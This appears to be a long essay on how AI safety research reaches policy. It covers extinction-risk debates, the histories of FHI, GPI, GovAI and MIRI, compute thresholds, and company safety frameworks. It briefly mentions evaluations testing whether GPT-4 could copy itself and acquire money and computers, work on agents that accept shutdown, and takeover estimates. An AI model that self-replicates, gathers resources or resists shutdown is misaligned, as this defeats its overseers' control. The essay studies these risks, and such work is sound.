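A mayor deciding whether to send reminder letters can consult several experiments that measured the same outcome in other places. If the letters fail, the town loses the cost of postage and will know within a year or two. Nobody can run such an experiment on human extinction. If a legislator votes for a safety rule and no catastrophe follows, the rule may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger.

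Research on how well a rule works may also not be enough to settle whether to adopt it when people disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost 100 units. If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the expected benefit is 0.1 × *p* × 100, or 10*p*, so the rule is worth adopting only if *p* is more than 10%. At Greenblatt's estimate of a 45% chance of an AI takeover, the benefit would be 4.5 units. An official who thought the chance was 5% would expect a benefit of 0.5 units and should reject the rule, even if they accepted all the research on its effects. The letters don't raise this problem, because nobody doubts that some people pay their taxes late.

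The letters also faced no organised opposition, unlike a rule that delays a profitable model. Mayors could introduce the letters alone, but a state legislator who becomes convinced that AI development needs an international agreement can't negotiate one.

Some AI policies, however, are much more like the tax letters. An agency could adopt a standard form for reporting AI accidents without deciding how likely extinction is, and a company could make one executive responsible for safety. Researchers could offer such measures to a random selection of agencies or companies and count how many had adopted them a year later. The Brazilian result is a better guide to whether they would do so than to the prospects of a treaty. For the larger and less certain dangers, a theorist who changed what officials believed about *p* might achieve more than a colleague with a better template, but none of these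 experiments tested an argument about a danger nobody had yet observed.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think that warnings about extinction do reach decision-makers and distract them from more pressing problems. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, replying to a May 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose, they conclude that making extinction a global priority would take attention and money away from addressing surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They compare extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which the world spends little because others are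 more pressing.

They also worry that rules designed for a future superintelligence could make present problems worse. For example, limits on the open release of models might help prevent an uncontrollable AI system, but could make it harder to examine today's systems or break up monopolies. They object to ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop, and they concede that the subject can draw policymakers' attention to AI safety. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a blunter editorial in *Nature*, whose view it disputes, as dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive.

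*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today. It divides the claim into two premises: that such talk has certain effects, such as making politicians concentrate on future developments, and that these effects, if they exist, draw attention away from present harms. The paper finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and in some cases has grown. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT, and attention to present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

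Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, addressed this difficulty with experiments. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

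Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great an impact each would have. The headlines about extinction did make people take it more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

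| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after headlines about extinction | Adjusted *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
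| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The other change is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, with a *P* value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, whose unadjusted *P* value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is therefore unlikely among the Americans in the third study, but half of the people in the second were British.

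In the third study, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They expected the two to have about the same impact if they happened. This fits the argument of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations. They say that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, advocates who talk only about extinction are more likely to be ignored by the public than to distract it from other problems.

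Hoes and Gilardi's studies are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people care less about bias or job losses. But they measured concern just after a single exposure, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger as highly concerning, whereas a legislature with limited time for hearings has to choose among them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

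The experiments did not measure research funding or legislative time, the main concerns of Richards and colleagues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and it also treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

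Researchers could test for effects on funding by tracking spending, but the result would depend on what they counted. Suppose that funders spend $10 million a year on present harms, and a new donor who cares only about extinction adds $10 million for work on that risk. The share spent on present harms falls from 100% to 50%, though the amount stays the same. If the original funders instead moved $5 million of their own money to extinction risk, the share would also fall to 50%, but work on present harms would lose half its budget. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what each funder would otherwise have supported. Legislative time is easier to study because a committee has a limited number of hours, and researchers could compare the subjects of its hearings before and after the statement of May 2023.

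## The record of four research institutes

The effects of an institute's work may take decades to judge, whereas an experiment on officials lasts a year or two. Four organisations have histories long enough to compare. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) belonged to Oxford University and have closed. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and then left the university. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has always worked outside universities.

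| Institute | Purpose | How it chose questions | Main outputs | How it ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005–2024 | To study the largest questions about humanity's future | Looked for important subjects that academics neglected | Concepts, books, researchers, new organisations | Oxford closed it |
| GPI, 2018–2025 | To work out how to do the most good | Looked for crucial questions that ordinary academic research would probably miss | Journal articles, working papers, young academics | Closed, with no reason in its published history |
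| GovAI, since 2017 | To help people govern advanced AI | Began with a broad agenda, then moved closer to what governments and companies needed | Policy research, advice, fellows | Left Oxford in 2021 |
| MIRI, since 2000 | To prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI | Began with mathematical problems, then asked what governments would need in order to halt AI development | Mathematical papers, a vocabulary, a bestselling book | Turned to public communication and governance |

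### A shelter for unfashionable questions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started FHI with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had become one of Oxford's largest donors. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). According to the report, the staff looked for important subjects that had no academic home, showed that progress was possible, drew in other researchers, and then left the subjects to them. Bostrom tried to give the staff time for this by removing the usual academic duties. They did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals fell over the years, according to Ough's history in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

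At first FHI only partly protected its researchers from funders' demands. Apart from Bostrom, it had only three salaried researchers, and they needed grants. An EU project on the ethics of enhancing human abilities took up much of their time. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters. Sandberg concedes that some of these probably did more to satisfy funders than to answer the questions the staff cared about.

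One of these funders, the reinsurance company Amlin, had noticed that insurers relied on the same few models of catastrophes, so an error in one model might hurt many companies at once. It paid FHI about £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and the two developed a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg considers this decision-oriented research useful but "not a natural fit". Another Oxford institute later helped continue it.

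Nobody had planned for AI to become FHI's best-known subject. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, before the book came out. Probably no official would have commissioned this work in 2009, which supports the view that some researchers should be free to follow a question without a client. But the same freedom led FHI to spend its first years mainly on human enhancement. By 2010 the staff had decided that this subject would probably have much less impact than AI or global catastrophes, and most of them moved to other subjects.

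FHI reached people in power. Eight of its researchers were invited to speak to the British parliament, and Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, in a speech to the UN General Assembly. A government minister also praised *Future Proof*, a report the institute co-wrote on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. This is evidence that people in power paid attention to FHI's work, but not that it changed their decisions.

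FHI's work on COVID-19 came closer to informing practical decisions. Its researchers set up a forecasting project that prepared analysis for officials from several governments and had 10,000 users a day. FHI could do this quickly because it already employed people who thought about pandemics, and its biosafety team had warned colleagues to prepare to work from home before most of Britain took the virus seriously. Dafoe's field-building model would predict this kind of readiness, but even here Sandberg doesn't say which policies the forecasts changed.

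Wide influence can also come from a misunderstanding. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers on an Oxford programme connected with FHI, estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg describes the figure as widely cited "and misunderstood". Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. A count of citations wouldn't show whether a minister who cited the figure understood this.

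### Why FHI closed

In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave FHI £13.3 million, roughly three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had provided in the institute's first decade or so. FHI grew to about 40 people. But its staff were employees of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had to process each appointment and grant, and much of the money remained unspent.

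In 2020 the faculty barred FHI from fundraising and, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions, from hiring. Researchers left and the institute could not replace them. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created its programme for young researchers, resigned and wrote Bostrom a letter that reached the faculty. In January 2023 a 1996 email became public in which Bostrom had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

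The reasons are less clear. Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) staff wrote in their closing statement of "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Oxford said only that it regularly reviewed how it organised research and had decided to close the institute, whose contribution it called important. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage FHI and had denied that the email played any part. Oxford has not contradicted this account. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a report from the time of the closure, noted that the faculty had not made public its reasons for the earlier freeze.

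Everything beyond this is partly guesswork. The former staff whom Ough interviewed all believed that the faculty's restrictions were meant to throttle them. They complained, for example, that one small grant had taken 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Other people said the institute made trouble for itself. Staff travelled without the required risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, so the faculty had to pay the bill. Cotton-Barratt's letter said that Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. The head of the faculty declined an interview, so Ough's account has much more from FHI's side than from the faculty's.

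The dates rule out some explanations. The email cannot have caused the freeze, because it became public more than two years later, though it may have made the institute harder to save. *Future Proof* and Johnson's speech both came in 2021, when the freeze was already in force, so a loss of political interest doesn't explain why Oxford closed FHI either. The faculty probably didn't object to FHI's subjects, because it also housed GPI, which worked on many of the same ones, until 2025. Ough describes GPI's work as easier for other academics to recognise as academic.

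According to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom may have made this difference harder to manage by protecting his staff, since by all accounts he spent little time dealing with the faculty. GCRI argues that a proposal has to work within the constraints of the place where people carry it out, and this applies to research institutes too. An institute can ignore academic fashion, but if a university employs its staff, someone has to keep the university willing to employ them.

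### Foundational research at GPI

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) tried to study similar questions in a way that other academics would accept. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their time and money.) GPI described its work as foundational, and prioritized projects that other academics were unlikely to do and that mattered most to someone trying to do good.

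This aim is hard to classify because GPI wanted to inform decisions, but its intended audience was anyone who wanted to do as much good as possible, which could mean a donor, a charity or a government. Much of its research was about how such a decision-maker should reason. For example, its philosophers asked whether it makes sense to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a certain but modest one. Suppose that a donor can save 1,000 lives for sure, or pay for a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion future lives. The second option has an expected value of 10,000 lives, ten times that of the first. Many people think a donor would be foolish to choose it, but any rule that avoids this conclusion has awkward consequences of its own. The answer could affect how a funder spends its whole budget, although no funder has asked for it by a particular date.

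The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists five books and a long series of papers, many in leading journals. Thirteen of the philosophy entries concern risks from AI. They include Elliott Thornley's work on the shutdown problem, which began as a puzzle for decision theorists and led to a paper with several co-authors on training agents that people can shut down. Only one of the thirteen, a submission to a UN report on governing AI, was clearly intended for officials.

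The list also gives some evidence that GPI was independent of its funders. Open Philanthropy and many others in effective altruism were worried about existential risk, but GPI employed David Thorstad, who published papers arguing that defenders of this concern had made mistakes in their calculations and that the case for a sudden explosion in machine intelligence was weak. A group that existed to support its funders' views would have had little reason to pay for this work.

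In 2023 GPI planned to become more empirical. Its new director, Eva Vivalt, was an economist who had looked for the best programmes for reducing poverty and found that the same programme had very different results in different places. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she wrote that GPI's economists had "largely focused on theoretical issues". She wanted them to keep doing theory but also test hypotheses, for instance about how to get people to use evidence, and explore psychology and AI. Decisions under uncertainty remained first on her list, because if results are hard to predict in global development, which researchers have studied for decades, they must be harder to predict elsewhere.

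The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) carried out part of the plan Vivalt had announced. It lists 19 works in psychology, 14 of them dated 2025, on subjects such as how people react to AI that might be conscious. *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (Global Priorities Institute, 2024) includes a separate agenda for psychology, alongside those for philosophy and economics. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 27 months after Vivalt's announcement, which was too soon to tell whether empirical research would have been more useful than the theory that came before it.

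GPI did not explain its closure in its published history. Open Philanthropy lists four grants for GPI's general support between 2021 and October 2023, worth about $11.2 million. This list does not establish that GPI then ran out of money, because a grant can cover several years and GPI had other donors. There is also no public evidence that the faculty treated GPI as it had treated FHI. The closure therefore does not show whether foundational research is worth funding.

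### GovAI leaves the university

GovAI started in 2017 as FHI's Governance of AI Program, under Allan Dafoe, and became the institute's largest team. FHI's staff had come to think that even a complete technical solution to AI safety would not be enough if nobody made companies and governments use it. Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) was extremely broad, covering what AI might become able to do, how countries and companies would compete over it, and what an ideal system for governing it would look like.

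GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI then grew, while the rest of FHI shrank. The two make an unusually good comparison because they had shared a building, a funder and an administration. FHI's senior staff had also discussed leaving, but they valued their connection with Oxford. The comparison is imperfect because GovAI's subject was becoming popular with governments and donors at the same time. It still suggests that an institute's fate can depend as much on who employs its staff as on whether they do theory.

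As an independent organisation, GovAI moved closer to particular decisions. In 2023 its researchers led a paper, with co-authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that proposed regulating the most advanced AI models through safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways of making companies comply. The European Commission also appointed GovAI's Markus Anderljung as one of the independent experts drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. He was a vice-chair of the group that dealt with companies' internal risk management. In that role he had to produce a text by a deadline, for a specific institution, on questions that others had set, whereas Dafoe's agenda had no such client.

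The work on request drew on people who had already spent years on the broad questions, such as Anderljung, who had also co-written *Future Proof*. But the Commission also appointed computer scientists and a former member of the European Parliament, who had learned what they needed elsewhere, so the agenda did not necessarily have to come first.

Working this closely with governments and companies could lead GovAI to avoid awkward subjects, the danger that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described in social media research. GovAI's growth doesn't show whether this has happened, because avoiding awkward subjects might help an organisation grow faster.

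### MIRI gives up on solving the problem in time

MIRI changed direction for a different reason. For most of its history it worked on mathematical theories of alignment, because it believed nobody could make a very capable system safe without first understanding what it means for such a system to reason and pursue goals. One of its best-known results, *Logical Induction* (2016), is about a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove them. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices, so a statement with a probability of 70% costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if it turns out to be true. The reasoner counts as good if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. MIRI's researchers showed that a computer program could meet this standard, though far too slowly for practical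 use.

Research of this kind produced elegant results but no method for making an advanced system safe. MIRI started a second, mostly secret programme in 2017 and wound much of it down in 2020 because progress had been too slow. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would now come before technical research. MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built a dangerous system, and had noticed that the public and politicians were much more willing to talk about the danger after ChatGPT. MIRI parted with its main team of mathematical theorists that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

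MIRI decided that answers to the mathematical questions would come too late, not that the questions were the wrong ones. In the formula *a* × *r* × *c* × *B*, its estimates of *a*, the chance of finding an answer, and *r*, the chance that the answer arrives in time, had fallen almost to zero, and no value of *B* can make up for that. Someone who expects advanced AI to take 30 years could agree with MIRI about the difficulty of the problem and still fund the mathematics.

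MIRI's new governance team published a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction: The Strategic Landscape and Actionable Research Questions*. The agenda describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and lists research questions about each. MIRI prefers that countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it. For this response, researchers could ask how governments would locate the necessary chips, how inspectors would check what a data centre was doing, and what terms rival countries might accept. Under another response, the United States would run a national AI project, and researchers would need to know how it could stop other countries from stealing its models.

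An engineer or a lawyer could start work on any of these questions now, which is a big change from asking what it means for a machine to have goals. But "actionable" overstates how usable research on a halt is when no major government has agreed to one. An official can't use a plan for inspecting data centres until an agreement allows inspections. The questions resemble the blueprints that Whittlestone recommends preparing in case politics changes, and MIRI's public campaign is meant to bring that change sooner.

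### Influence through people

All four organisations trained people, which may be the most important thing they did. Jan Leike worked at FHI, then led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Dafoe left GovAI for Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped to build GovAI, moved to OpenAI and later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI safety institute. Several of FHI's junior researchers worked on loan to the government as technology advisers. Someone inside an institution can answer questions on the day they come up, including ones that researchers did not foresee when writing their papers.

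GPI's pre-doctoral programme for economists lists 14 placements, all at universities, including MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics. If time is short, these are weaker results than jobs in government, but a student who becomes a professor can train dozens of others.

A list of successful alumni doesn't show how much an institute contributed to their success. People who apply for an AI policy fellowship already want to work in the field, and the selectors pick those who seem most likely to do well. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 60 of 100 fellows work on AI policy two years later, and so do 45 of 100 applicants who almost got in. The fellowship then added about 15 people to the field. If each place cost £20,000, each extra person cost about £133,000, compared with £33,000 if all 60 are counted.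 Even 15 may overstate the benefit, because a fellow who takes a job in government often takes it from another qualified candidate, and the benefit is only the difference between what the two would achieve.

Having a researcher inside the relevant institution may also achieve less than one would hope. The windfall clause's main author, Cullen O'Keefe, went to work at OpenAI, one of the few companies that could have adopted it, but the clause still ended up among Green-Lowe's orphaned policies. Even an employee who knows an idea perfectly can't put it into a company's charter unless the people who would lose money by it agree.

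It isn't clear that this influence reduced the danger. Ough credits Leike with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models more helpful and less offensive, but it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which brought in money to build more powerful ones. *Superintelligence* raises a similar problem. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both praised it, and in 2015 they co-founded OpenAI. They might have done so without the book, but if it encouraged them, FHI's most successful warning also helped start one of the companies in the race that Bengio now wants safety researchers to leave.

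### How far institutes can judge themselves

Most information about these organisations comes from people who worked for them, and an institute that needs donations has a reason to describe its work as important. Sandberg wasn't raising money for FHI when he published its final report, because it had already closed, but he had worked there for 18 years. He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, and that for many ideas FHI "was not the only early actor". Ough worked independently and interviewed people on several sides, although *Asterisk* discloses that it receives funding from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's largest donor.

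Admissions of failure are usually more credible than boasts because they go against the speaker's interest. MIRI's statement that its research had not progressed fast enough is a good example, though it was not entirely against MIRI's interest because it also supports the institute's new strategy. The case for halting AI development is much stronger if alignment is too hard to solve in time. Researchers who are more hopeful about alignment would say that MIRI showed only that its own approach was too slow.

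Institutes also tend to report what is easy to count. GPI can list its papers and workshops, and GovAI can list its staff, but these counts don't measure whether either institute has reduced risk. Bostrom kept a score for FHI on an office whiteboard. It rose slowly over the years and fell after setbacks, and he told Ough that the way he calculated it was "shrouded in mystery". The score may have been partly a joke, but an institute with such broad aims would have found it hard to design a serious one.

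The choice of these four cases creates a further bias, because people rarely write histories of research groups that lost their funding early and had no influence. The abandoned projects inside each institute are a little more informative, because the institutes chose them before knowing how they would turn out. FHI's work on human enhancement and MIRI's secret research programme both took years and led to much less than their founders had hoped.

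An institute could test itself as the AI Futures Project tested its scenario, by writing down at the start of each project what it expects to change, who would have to change it and by when. The expected change might be a clause in a particular bill for a practical study, or a researcher in another field using the concept within five years for a theoretical one. The institute could publish the results for every project, including those that led nowhere, and let someone who doesn't depend on the same donors check them. Many good theoretical projects would fail this test, and a funder would have to expect that, but the funder could then see how many projects failed for each one that succeeded.

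## Three ideas that went from papers into rules

An institute can affect policy in so many ways that its contribution is hard to isolate, so it is easier to follow a single idea. Political scientists do this with a method called process tracing. They put drafts, citations, meetings and job changes in chronological order, look for evidence that one led to another, and ask what would probably have happened without the research.

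Dates can rule out a paper as a source, since it can't have influenced a law that legislators had already finished. A similarity between the paper and the law is weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a paper supplied a figure in a later law. If it did, the two figures have an 80% chance of matching. If it didn't, they might still have a 40% chance, because drafters like round numbers. A match would then raise the probability that the paper was the source only from 50% to 67%. An official document naming the paper would be stronger evidence. If such a document had a 50% chance of existing when the paper was the source and a 5% chance when it wasn't, finding it would raise the probability from 50% to 91%. Even if the paper was the source, somebody else might have supplied the same idea a month later.

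### Counting operations

Several governments have regulated AI models according to their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training them. For most language models a good estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* should count only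 those.

Outsiders often know neither number. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the forecasting institute Epoch AI then works from details of the hardware and how long the company used it. For example, 25,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 50% of capacity they perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶, so someone who had to guess the percentage couldn't tell whether the model had crossed a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

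The measure came from research that was not done for regulators. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Using this formula, they found that models got steadily better at predicting text as parameters, data and compute increased. Policy researchers later saw that compute could serve as a rough warning of dangerous abilities, and that a company could calculate it before training began. In July 2023 the GovAI-led paper on regulating advanced models gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold. President Biden's executive order used the same figure three months later.

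| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | Company reports training and safety tests to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | Duties began in August 2025 |
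| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Safety rules, audits and a means of shutdown | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with further duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Published reports and frameworks, incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |

The 400-billion-parameter model would come under the European rule but none of the American ones.

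The American figure may not have come from the GovAI-led paper. 10²⁶ is a round number, somewhat above what the largest models of 2023 were thought to have used, and the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* lists Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among those who recommended it. The decision to use a compute threshold at all is better evidence that research mattered. Without AI researchers' influence, officials would more likely have based the rule on a company's size or a product's use. Researchers had already speculated that a very general system might have dangerous abilities that nobody intended, scaling research provided something to measure, and ChatGPT gave politicians a reason to act.

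### Strong models below the threshold

In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This weakens the rule that his earlier work had helped make possible. Public estimates had typically been too high. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish had clarified that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning.

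This matters most in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature's analysis of the bill, explains that a "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained even one is a frontier developer, so the law covers Anthropic if any of its models is above the threshold. For frontier models, companies must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical incidents. For other models, the law doesn't require a report and merely encourages companies to report incidents. A Claude model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU's threshold, could be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside both requirements.

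The disclosure doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Our World in Data puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any model. But about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure, so nobody outside the companies can say how many strong models used less than 10²⁶ operations.

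A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. The Reason Foundation, which likes the law's narrow scope, warns that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, abilities that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take 5 × 10²⁵ by January 2027.

The vetoed bill, California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have dealt with this by having a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to a board's approval. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, which take effect only if legislators pass them. The department's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists some of what the department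 must consider: whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Compute does well on the first two of these and rather badly on the third, but none of them concerns whether the models above the threshold are the dangerous ones. When people choose a rule because it is easy to apply, they can overlook whether it covers the right cases. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, yet a year later he signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold. The threshold still works well for sparing universities and small start-ups from rules meant for a few large companies.

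Researchers are already discussing a replacement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss measures what a model has learned rather than how much compute was used to train it, so it would reflect efficiency improvements that a compute measure would not. But it doesn't measure abilities that a model acquires later through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for this and other drawbacks.

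The problem is harder for treaties, because some plans for an international agreement depend on inspectors finding every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN fears that clusters too small to attract inspectors may already be large enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guessed that a model like the first Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would reduce this to 10²⁶. Inspectors could still find such a project, but they would have to look for smaller ones each year.

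### Safety frameworks

A second idea was to regulate models according to what they can do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several companies and institutes urged developers to test models for dangerous abilities and use the results when deciding whether to train or release them. The group that became METR had already tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computers. Theorists had worried about this for years, but to test it, METR's researchers had to design tasks that a model would pass or fail.

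Anthropic published the first full framework in September 2023 and credited METR's ideas. The framework defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the levels of protection in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stricter safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the next May. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to publish their own frameworks.

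The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example of a test for biological weapons risk. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Someone then has to decide how large an increase is acceptable. GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1% a year. Righetti put the expected toll of that increase at 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain.

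This research is meant to inform decisions, and it is much more useful to a company than a general warning about bioweapons. It doesn't determine what risk the company should accept. GovAI's researchers also surveyed experts on who should set such thresholds, and most agreed that no single party should do so alone.

Legislators have mostly let companies set their own risk thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety frameworks became legal duties. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, companies are expected to define risk levels by measurable model abilities, including at least one level that no current model has reached. California and New York have passed laws that require frameworks, as has Illinois, according to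 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In China, a government-backed laboratory and a social enterprise have published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop a release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory.

The evidence that research influenced policy is better here than for compute, because the steps from METR's tests to Anthropic's policy and from company policies to law are all public. The laws require the same kind of document that companies were already writing. Without this research, regulators might have borrowed from aviation or nuclear power, as Stelling and colleagues did when they drew up their 65 criteria. Doing so could have taken longer, but the resulting rules might have been stricter, since companies are likely to write policies they find acceptable.

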